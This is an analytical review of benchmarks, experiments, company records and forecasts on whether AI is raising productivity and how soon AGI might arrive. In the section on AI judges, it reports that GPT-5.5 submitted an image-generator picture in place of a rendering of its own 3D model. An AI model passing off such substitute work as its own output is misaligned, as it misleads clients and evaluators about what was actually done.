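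This probably understates the savings somewhat, because professionals can often fix a flawed product without starting again, and human work usually needs review too. But the formula doesn't account for catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses.

GDPval's tasks are also more self-contained than most jobs. Each request includes all the necessary information, and the model never has to consult a colleague or use a company's own software. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context.

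### Whole freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on whole projects that people have sold online. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work. They added projects from other sources and removed unsuitable ones, which left 240, including building plans, animations, product designs and video games. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and $633.

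Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most evaluators consider the AI's work acceptable and at least as good as the freelancer's. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the AI's work failed, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two people who each rejected 95% of the work at random would agree about 90% of the time.

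| Agent or model | Automation rate | Published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | October 2025 |
| Manus | 2.5% | October 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Before July 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | July 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | July 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | Later leaderboard |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Later leaderboard |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Later leaderboard |

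The July scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the latest come from the leaderboard of Scale Labs, which developed the test with the Center. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder give Fable 5 a slightly higher score of 16.1%. Each project counts for about 0.4 percentage points, so Opus 5.5 leads Astra by one project.

The best score rose more than sixfold between October 2025 and July 2026, doubling about every three and a half months. Part of that rise came from a better setup. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with over 30 professional programs and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. It also added a second agent that criticised the first agent's work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The older scores come from earlier setups,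 so the comparison doesn't show how much the models themselves improved.

The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. If every Fable 5 project had used its full budget, the cost would have been about $950 for each project that a client would accept, more than the average freelancer's price. The true cost was lower because the Center set the limit high enough that most projects wouldn't reach it. But a client would also have to work out which sixth of the projects was acceptable.

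The Center also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which it adjusted to match human verdicts on older models. The judge gave Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, compared with 8.3% from people. The older models had averaged 3.3%, so the improvement was nearly sixfold by the judge's score but two and a half times by the human score. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. Trends that rely on AI judges therefore deserve some suspicion, even if the judges rank the models correctly, as this one mostly did.

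### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons on GDPval and completed 1.7% of the projects on RLI. The model is the same, so the difference must come mainly from the tests.

RLI's pass mark explains little of the difference between GPT-5's results on RLI and GDPval. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its GDPval comparisons, and graders considered about 29% of its losing products bad or worse. At most about 18% of its GDPval work was therefore unfit for use, whereas RLI evaluators rejected 98% of its work.

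Task length doesn't seem to explain the difference in results, even though RLI projects take people longer than GDPval tasks. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. But success on RLI doesn't fall with human working time, which is why the Center for AI Safety decided against calculating time horizons from it. Current models can finish some work in minutes that would take a person hours, such as digital art or code, yet fail to transcribe music that a skilled person would write down quickly.

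The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval tasks mostly produce documents, spreadsheets and slides. Many RLI projects are in design, video, audio and architecture, where agents have to check their work by looking, listening or trying it out. Mazeika and colleagues found that the early agents often failed to check. For example, they submitted an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, or drew a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next. About 18% of the work contained corrupt or unusable files. Most of the few successes were in audio, images, writing and simple data graphics.

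Neither test is a fair sample of all work. RLI leaves out back-end programming, which is hard to judge in its web-based viewer and which models tend to be good at. It also leaves out tutoring and project management, which involve dealing with people. GDPval has a similar gap and also leaves out physical work.

RLI also overstates human performance. It counts the freelancer's version as a success by definition, but a second freelancer with the same brief would probably fail to match it on some projects. The human score to compare with 21% is therefore below 100%.

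Research is even harder to specify in advance than a freelance project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and people who have already answered a question their own way may judge other answers strictly. Still, the outcome fits METR's finding in November that none of the AI evaluations designed by models was useful.

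### Early trials of people using AI

*What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026) summarises many experiments on how much AI improves people's work. In one of the first, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 444 professionals writing tasks such as press releases and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT worked faster and wrote better texts, and the weakest writers gained the most.

The phrase "jagged frontier", meaning the uneven boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly, comes from a 2023 trial with 758 management consultants. On tasks GPT-4 could handle, consultants who used it finished 25% faster, and graders rated their work 40% higher. On a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than those who worked alone, apparently because they trusted its wrong answers.

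In a 2023 trial, developers with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, built a simple web server 56% faster than those without it. In trials at three companies with nearly 5,000 developers, those with the tool completed about 26% more code changes. But faster work doesn't always improve a business. In a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, an adviser based on GPT-4 had no significant effect on average revenue or profit. Owners who had been doing well before the trial gained about 15%, while the weaker ones lost 8 to 10%.

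These results can't show whether productivity gains grow with each model generation. The 25% gain for consultants and the 56% gain for programmers come from different people doing different work, so a later trial could find a larger gain for reasons unrelated to the model.

### Varying the model

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) solved this problem by varying the model and keeping the work the same. He recruited 300 professional translators from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. They first translated one text without help, which measured their skill. He then randomly assigned each of them to one of 13 language models or to a control group without AI, and they translated five more short texts. Three experienced translators graded each translation from 1 to 7, and a grade of at least 6 earned a $2 bonus.

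The control group needed ten minutes per text and the translators with AI just under seven. Among those with AI, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model had these effects:

| Outcome | Change per tenfold increase in training compute |
|---|---|
| Time per text | 12.3% less |
| Grade | 0.25 points higher |
| Earnings per minute, with bonuses | 16.1% more |
| Time per text, slower translators | 21.1% less |
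| Time per text, faster translators | 4.9% less |

Better models mostly helped translators who had been slow without them. For the faster translators, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

Merali's result is the closest to a direct test of whether uplift grows exponentially. He fitted a straight line in which each tenfold increase in compute saves translators 51 seconds. If compute grows fourfold a year, the rate he cites, they save about 31 seconds more each year. The line can't continue beyond another eight tenfold increases, because translation time would then reach zero.

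One could also assume that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining task time by 12.3%. Translators' speed would then grow exponentially, but it would double only about every nine years, while compute doubles every six months. The models in the experiment covered little more than a hundredfold range of compute, which is too narrow to show which curve fits better. On either curve, rapid exponential growth in compute improves people's work only slowly.

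The experiment also covers only one skill and texts that take ten minutes, with models from 2024 or earlier that could only assist. Someone who hands a whole book to a later model and checks the result might save far more time. Models trained with more compute also tend to be newer, so some of the gains Merali attributes to compute may have come from better methods.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

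METR's first developer trial, using data from February to June 2025, tested experienced programmers on long-running projects they knew well. As Imas describes it, 16 open-source developers submitted 246 tasks of about two hours each, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. It made them 19% slower, though they thought afterward that it had made them about 20% faster.

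The slowdown is consistent with the Copilot trial because the tasks differed. The Copilot trial used a simple web server, a standard task with many examples in AI training data, while these developers were working on large projects whose unwritten rules they already knew. Their estimates of how AI affected their own speed were off by almost 40 percentage points, which may be the more lasting finding because it gives a reason to distrust any uplift figure based on surveys.

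METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and newer tools. METR (2026) published the results in February with a warning that they were unreliable.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
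| From August 2025, new | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Only the ten returning developers had a speedup of about 20%, the figure news reports gave for this trial. The speedup was much smaller among the new developers, who were nearly five times as numerous. The intervals for both groups include no effect.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

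A trial can miss most of AI's effect if developers hold back the tasks on which AI saves the most time. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and two 20-hour tasks that AI cuts to two hours each. If the developer submits only the eight short tasks, the measured saving is 5%. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the work from 56 hours to about 19, a saving of about 66%.

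TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for signs of this in the tasks developers did submit. The average speedup was 6%, but 12% for tasks on which developers had predicted a large benefit. This supports METR's view that the tasks developers didn't submit would have raised the result, but it can't show by how much because nobody timed those tasks.

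Other problems make even the direction of the error less certain. Some developers ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to report how long a task took. Others chose different tasks because they had AI, or produced work of different quality with it. If the tasks they chose were less valuable, finishing them quickly didn't necessarily make the developers more productive.

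METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but its update calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the data suggest a "material acceleration" from newer models. The update's wording fits the results better because the intervals include zero.

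METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or a return to fixed tasks that developers don't choose themselves. It could also assign each person to work entirely with or without AI. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. The bias gets worse as AI improves, because more people refuse to give it up. A series of such trials could therefore show flat uplift while the true uplift was rising quickly.

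### Whether the gap is growing

AI working alone has overtaken professionals on one broad class of work, self-contained office tasks with complete instructions. On GDPval, the best model went from slightly below parity with professionals to well above it in about a year. AI is still far behind people on complete freelance projects, though it has narrowed the gap by raising its success rate from 2.5% to 21%.

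AI's speed advantage over people on GDPval tasks has shrunk. GPT-4o was 327 times as fast as a person and GPT-5 only 90 times as fast, because newer models spend longer reasoning. Speed alone is a poor measure of the productivity gap, since newer models are still more useful to a professional because less of their work needs redoing.

The time people spend checking AI's work limits how much it speeds them up. If GPT-5's review and working times still applied, a win rate of 74% would make a professional about 1.9 times as fast as one without AI. A perfect win rate would make them about 3.6 times as fast, because reviewing the result would still take nearly two hours. A larger speedup would require professionals to check less, or AI to produce work that is easier to check.

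Uplift has probably grown with model generations. In the GDPval calculation, it went from a loss of time with GPT-4o to a small saving with GPT-5. Merali found a steady gain from larger models, and METR's returning developers went from being slower with AI to being faster, though with wide uncertainty. None of these experiments found uplift doubling every few months, the way METR's time horizon has. But the developers who say they gain the most from AI are also the least willing to work without it for a trial, so trials may understate uplift.

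People who rely on AI may also become worse at working without it. In another trial that Imas summarises, Shen and Tamkin (2025) had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be chance. They then scored 50% on a quiz without AI, compared with 67% for the others. If such losses last, the gap between working with and without AI will be larger in later trials, even if the AI hasn't improved.

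## Records of AI use in companies and the economy

METR's second developer trial had problems because many people refused to work without AI. Company records avoid this because they cover staff who use AI as much as they like. But the records have no comparison group, and each company decides what to publish.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI reported how often AI agents succeed at the tasks its research staff give them. These staff include people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded on tasks whose outcome could be determined. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would take, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks.

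OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. This may make the agents look more capable than they are, because it is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether a research plan was sensible. A person also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

OpenAI's November update revised the method and estimated how often agents succeed on their own.

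| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that part of this gain may come from researchers delegating different tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The effect could be large, because success varies greatly with the kind of work.

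| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The second and fourth figures come from an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If researchers delegated only the first and last kinds of work in the table, and monitoring grew from a fifth of those tasks to three fifths, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

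The mix of work may have changed in this way. OpenAI's September post describes notable growth in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work that agents do best. But it also reports that researchers increasingly delegate higher-level tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. Separating the two effects would require success rates for a fixed mix of work.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

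Naam argues that these records contradict the benchmark trends. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its model Gemini 4 Argon. Based on the models' ECI scores, he would expect 80% time horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

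A constant gap would only push back the predicted dates. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so with a doubling every four months, performance on real tasks would trail the benchmark by about 20 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

Part of the 33-fold gap comes from the conversion between ECI scores and horizons. On METR's chart, the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview is about four hours, 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. The rest comes from extrapolating to models that scored higher on the index.

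The human times may also be for different kinds of people. METR's hired workers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same few issues, so familiarity with the code could explain a 15-fold gap. This assumes that OpenAI's estimates are for someone who already knows its code, which seems reasonable because its own researchers set the tasks. Naam allows for a tenfold difference between specialists and general programmers, but notes that his gaps are larger.

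Nobody knows how often a person would succeed at the same requests, either. The professionals METR hired failed about half of their attempts at its longer tasks. A new colleague working from a researcher's hasty instructions might well fail even short tasks one time in five.

Whether the gap is growing depends heavily on the success rate. Applying METR's formula to OpenAI's two ranges of task length, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as their midpoints, gives these rough horizons:

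| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The horizon grew at close to METR's pace at a 50% success rate but hardly grew at 80%. The 80% result fits Naam's claim, though the exact match with his 16 minutes is partly coincidence, because he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools.

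The 80% row is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the four- to eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes and its doubling time six months. Worse results on long tasks would have made the estimated growth faster because they make the fitted curve steeper. If the curves for both months have the same slope, the assumption that worked better on METR's data, the horizon doubled about every three and a half months at any success rate.

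These calculations don't refute Naam, because results on short tasks are better evidence about an 80% horizon than results on long tasks. But four months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, can't establish that the gap is growing.

His allowance for impossible requests also matters. If a tenth of all requests were impossible, a measured success rate of 72% would mean 80% on the rest. On the October line, that would double the 80% horizon to 32 minutes. The measured rate could also be too high, because the classifier may accept flawed work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take people considerable time to correct.

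Naam's claim about the level is better supported. METR itself expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and a factor of 33 or 41 is well within that range.

### What Google reports

Naam had data for only one period at Google, which isn't enough to show a trend. The mix of tasks there may also differ from OpenAI's, so the figures of nine and 16 minutes are a poor way to compare the two companies' models.

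In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model's safety report, Google assesses how far AI has automated the company's own research. Google concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research and development as a whole, though it is automating some parts of the process with people still involved.

This differs sharply from METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both could be right, since the companies may use AI differently or be at different stages. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat Anthropic's acceleration as typical of the industry.

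According to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads*, Google says that using Gemini 4 Argon in its coding tool helped increase code submissions by agents by more than 35%, while rollbacks, in which programmers undo a change, fell by nearly a third. The Chrome team also used Argon to separate the browser's core handling of web pages from an old folder of about six million lines of code, which Google says took weeks instead of months.

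The fall in rollbacks is useful because it gives some indication of quality, which a count of submissions doesn't. But both figures come from a product launch. In his review of the safety documents, *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*, Mowshowitz complains that Google sometimes switches which older model it compares Argon with so that Argon always comes out ahead.

### Shares of code and hours of work

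Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it introduced an R&D Automation Index, which measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The index rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The share of a company's code written by AI doesn't measure how much its total output has grown. Suppose the company's programmers used to write 100 units of code a month. If AI now writes 80 units and people write 20, the AI share is 80% and total output is unchanged. If AI writes 400 units and people still write 100, the share is also 80%, but total output is five times as high. The share also doesn't measure whether any extra code was worth writing.

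*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop, describes a split among observers. Some see the use of AI in laboratories as a sign that fully automated research is coming, while others consider it an ordinary extension of existing software tools. A high share of AI-written code is compatible with both views. Compilers, which translate programmers' instructions for the machine, have long written nearly all machine code without replacing programmers.

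OpenAI reports that agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of work per researcher per day in October, 11 times as much as in May. At that rate, agent hours per researcher double about every six weeks. The median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October. Over 250 working days, the October figure would come to $600,000.

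These are the fastest-growing quantities in OpenAI's records, but they are inputs. Success on tasks of two to four hours took seven months to double. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 for Epoch AI's version. The rates cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so the small difference between them is weak evidence of acceleration.

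Agent hours have increased elevenfold since May without producing a visible jump in the index. One possible reason is that researchers did much of the work behind the October models before agent use rose sharply. Another is that an extra agent hour is worth much less than a human hour, because a researcher who starts 16 agents can't give each one the attention she would give a single agent.

OpenAI's count of experiments has a similar weakness. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly. OpenAI notes that as automation spreads, the tasks hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

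So far, those tasks include finding the main ideas. Infobae reports that researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and that models then helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers working on the initial training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

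OpenAI also asked 101 research employees what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was up to 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. If output were proportional to staff, a team would need agents to make it about 1.7 times as productive to break even after losing 40% of its people. That is close to the 1.4 to 2 times reported for the value of work in METR's staff survey, and far below the 12-fold uplift in Anthropic's Slack polls. The question was hypothetical, though.

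### From more code to more software

Several studies find large increases in coding activity outside the AI companies. He and colleagues reported in July 2026 that pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) per developer had reached 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match, so the extra releases may have added little for users.

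Bottlenecks can explain much of the difference between coding activity and releases. If coding takes up a share s of the work on a release, and AI makes coding a times as fast, the whole release becomes

speedup = 1 / (1 − s + s/a)

times as fast. A 180% increase in coding activity corresponds to a = 2.8. With s = 0.36, the formula gives a speedup of 1.3, which matches the 30% increase in releases. Coding would then account for just over a third of the work, with the rest going to tasks such as design, testing and review.

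| Coding speed | Releases, if coding is 36% of the work |
|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 1.30 times |
| 10 times | 1.48 times |
| 100 times | 1.55 times |
| Unlimited | 1.56 times |

After the first row, even very large improvements in coding add little. The number of releases could level off while AI's coding ability kept growing exponentially, until AI also sped up the other work. The calculation assumes that AI doesn't change how long that work takes, but a large increase in code can slow review, and better code can speed up testing.

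In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The profit question was yes-or-no, so the answers can miss growing gains. A company whose profit rose by 1% thanks to AI one year and 5% the next counts the same in both years. Still, the unchanged share suggests that wider use of agents hasn't yet brought many more companies a profit they can attribute to AI.

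### How many firms and workers use AI

Adoption surveys give very different numbers. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), compare several of them.

| Survey | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | March 2026 | About 17% of firms use AI |
| McKinsey | November 2025 | 88% of firms use AI |
| Gallup | Late 2025 | 50% of US workers have used AI at work, 13% use it daily |
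| Pew Research Center | September 2025 | 21% of US workers use AI for at least some of their work |

The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of 200,000 American firms, very few of which are large. McKinsey's sample isn't representative and includes many large corporations. Baily and colleagues think this explains much of the gap between the two surveys' estimates of AI use, since large firms appear to use AI far more than small ones. The Census figure better reflects the typical firm, but it can understate how many people work at firms that use AI.

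The Census series is also better for measuring growth because it repeats the same question. Adoption rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. If that growth were exponential, adoption would double about every 28 months, far more slowly than METR's time horizon. Adoption can't exceed 100%, so it could double only twice more.

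None of these surveys measures how much work AI does. A firm that uses a chatbot for one newsletter counts as an adopter, just like one that has rebuilt its customer service around agents. Half of workers have tried AI at work, but only 13% use it daily, which suggests that much of the use is shallow.

Use is also uneven across the economy. In May 2026, 31% of job advertisements in the information sector, which employs many programmers, mentioned AI skills, compared with 7% across all sectors. Kane and Baily's earlier case studies of the information, healthcare, finance and electricity sectors found companies experimenting with AI in all four. Regulation, a shortage of skills and high costs often held them back, and some projects disappointed.

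### National productivity

The best-known cautious projection comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. He estimated that AI could do or assist with about 20% of tasks, and that using it would be profitable within ten years for 23% of those. That comes to 4.6% of the economy. With an average saving of 14.4%, the gain is

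0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066,

or about 0.66% in total over ten years. This is the gain in total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital combined.

The savings come from experiments with early models, including Noy and Zhang's writing trial. Later models can do more, so the estimates of the share of tasks affected and the saving on each may both be too low. If AI affected three times as many tasks and saved twice as much on each, the gain would be six times as large, or about 4% over the decade, which is only about 0.4% a year. Exponential growth in capability raises the gain only if it makes AI profitable for more tasks or increases the saving on each, and neither the share of tasks nor the saving can exceed 100%.

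Acemoglu's method mainly counts savings on existing tasks, so it is weakest where AI creates new products or speeds up research. Baily and colleagues concentrate on those effects. They distinguish ordinary inventions from general-purpose technologies, which spread widely, lead to further inventions and keep improving. An ordinary invention that raises output per hour by 10% might add about one percentage point a year to productivity growth while firms adopt it over a decade, then add nothing, whereas a general-purpose technology can keep producing new gains.

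They also consider whether generative AI is an "invention in the method of invention", which makes research cheaper and so raises productivity growth for longer. They find suggestive evidence that it fits both descriptions and expect labour productivity to grow faster. However, they argue from the technology's properties and don't estimate when the effect will occur or how large it will be.

Baily and colleagues stress that better benchmark results raise labour productivity only if people can accomplish more for the same input costs. A company that spends $2,400 a day on agents for each researcher therefore benefits only if the agents add more than that to the value of the researcher's work.

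The benefits of AI can also take years to appear in national statistics. A bank that buys an AI system may first have to connect it to old software, retrain staff and change its approval rules. The hours spent on this work count as labour immediately, but the extra output comes later, so measured productivity can fall at first. Recessions, hiring and other investment also affect national figures, so it is hard to attribute a change of a few tenths of a percentage point to AI.

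Even without any delay, AI capability could grow rapidly while national figures remained weak. The formula for software releases also works for a whole economy. If AI doubles people's speed during 5% of all working hours and changes nothing else, output per hour rises by 2.6%. If it makes them 100 times as fast during those same hours, output per hour rises by 5.2%. Doubling their speed during 20% of working hours would raise it by 11%.

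## Forecasts of AGI built on the trends

People who expect AGI soon mostly extrapolate fast-growing measures such as METR's time horizon, because adoption and output grow much more slowly. A forecaster has to make five choices to turn a trend into a date.

| Choice | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | 50% time horizon | Plentiful, but mostly from tasks that software can score |
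| Growth rate | Doubling every four months | Good for the long run, weak for any single year |
| Threshold for AGI | One working month, or one working year | Almost none |
| Discount for messy real work | 33-fold | A few company records, which disagree |
| Speeding up or slowing down | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Some, mostly from one company |

The weakest part of these forecasts is their threshold for AGI. METR's original paper predicted that, if its results carried over to real software work, AI would within five years automate many software tasks that take people a month. Many readers took this as a forecast of AGI, since few jobs require anyone to plan more than a month ahead, but Second Thoughts argues that they misread it. METR's longer tasks scored an average of 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9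 and 15. Progress on messier work could also be slower, just as wind turbines have fallen in price more slowly than solar panels.

### From 16 hours to a date

Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026. Taking 16 hours as the starting point, the number of doublings needed to reach a threshold of H hours is

log₂(H / 16).

A working month of about 167 hours is 3.4 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 7.0 doublings away. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the wait from spring 2026.

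| Threshold | Doublings | At 3 months each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 3.4 | 10 months (early 2027) | 14 months (mid-2027) | 24 months (spring 2028) |
| Working year | 7.0 | 21 months (early 2028) | 28 months (summer 2028) | 49 months (spring 2030) |
| Working month, with 33-fold discount | 8.4 | 25 months (spring 2028) | 34 months (early 2029) | 59 months (early 2031) |
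| Working year, with 33-fold discount | 12.0 | 36 months (spring 2029) | 48 months (spring 2030) | 84 months (spring 2033) |

The discount, which adds 5.0 doublings, is Naam's estimate for OpenAI's real research tasks. Adding a fixed number of doublings assumes that horizons on real tasks grow as fast as those on benchmarks. If horizons on real tasks double only every seven months, a horizon of one working year is 84 months away instead of 48.

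Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates a much smaller discount. It estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, which would add four to six months to a forecast. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, it estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer than on the suite. Across all these estimates, a 16-hour horizon on METR's suite becomes anything from half an hour to 320 hours, depending on the kind of work.

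The forecast date also depends on the required success rate. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours, so a forecaster who wants 80% reliability has to add two doublings, or eight months.

Whether a forecast assumes that doubling times shrink or grow matters more the further away the threshold is. Twelve doublings take 48 months at a constant four months each. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 29 months, and if each takes 10% longer, they take 86. The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters, and the one that controls this effect can move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR's simpler model has eight parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI R&D in about 2032.

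### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones, defined mostly by what an AI company would choose to do:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.
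- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the closest to AGI.

The model originally dated the Automated Coder from METR's time horizon. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described this method as having "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows which horizon would mark the milestone, or whether any finite one would. They now give more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

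months to go = T · log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1)).

Here U is today's uplift, U* is the uplift at the milestone and T is the doubling time of uplift minus 1. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, chose median values of 2 for U, 20 for U* and five months for T. With these values, uplift minus 1 must double 4.2 times, which takes 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

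| Uplift today | Doubling time | Months to a 20-fold uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 |
| 4 | 5 months | 13 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 |

The exact threshold matters less here than with time horizons. Using the full model's median uplift at the milestone, 32, would add only three and a half months. But today's uplift is much harder to measure than a time horizon. The fourfold figure comes from an April survey of Anthropic's staff, while Kokotajlo takes 1.04 as a rough lower bound from METR's second developer trial. Replacing the fourfold figure with 1.04 moves the date by more than two and a half years.

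The model can also use revenue. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it reaches the milestone. Time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which struck him. However, he guessed the parameters for all three, and the forecasters admit they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. His co-author Eli Lifland moved his own dates later to allow for unknown mistakes, and another co-author, Brendan Halstead, cut the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

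METR's report on Anthropic then changed the forecasts sharply. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

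They calculate from METR's figures that AI is progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate, and they combine several ways of extending the trend.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
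| Growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
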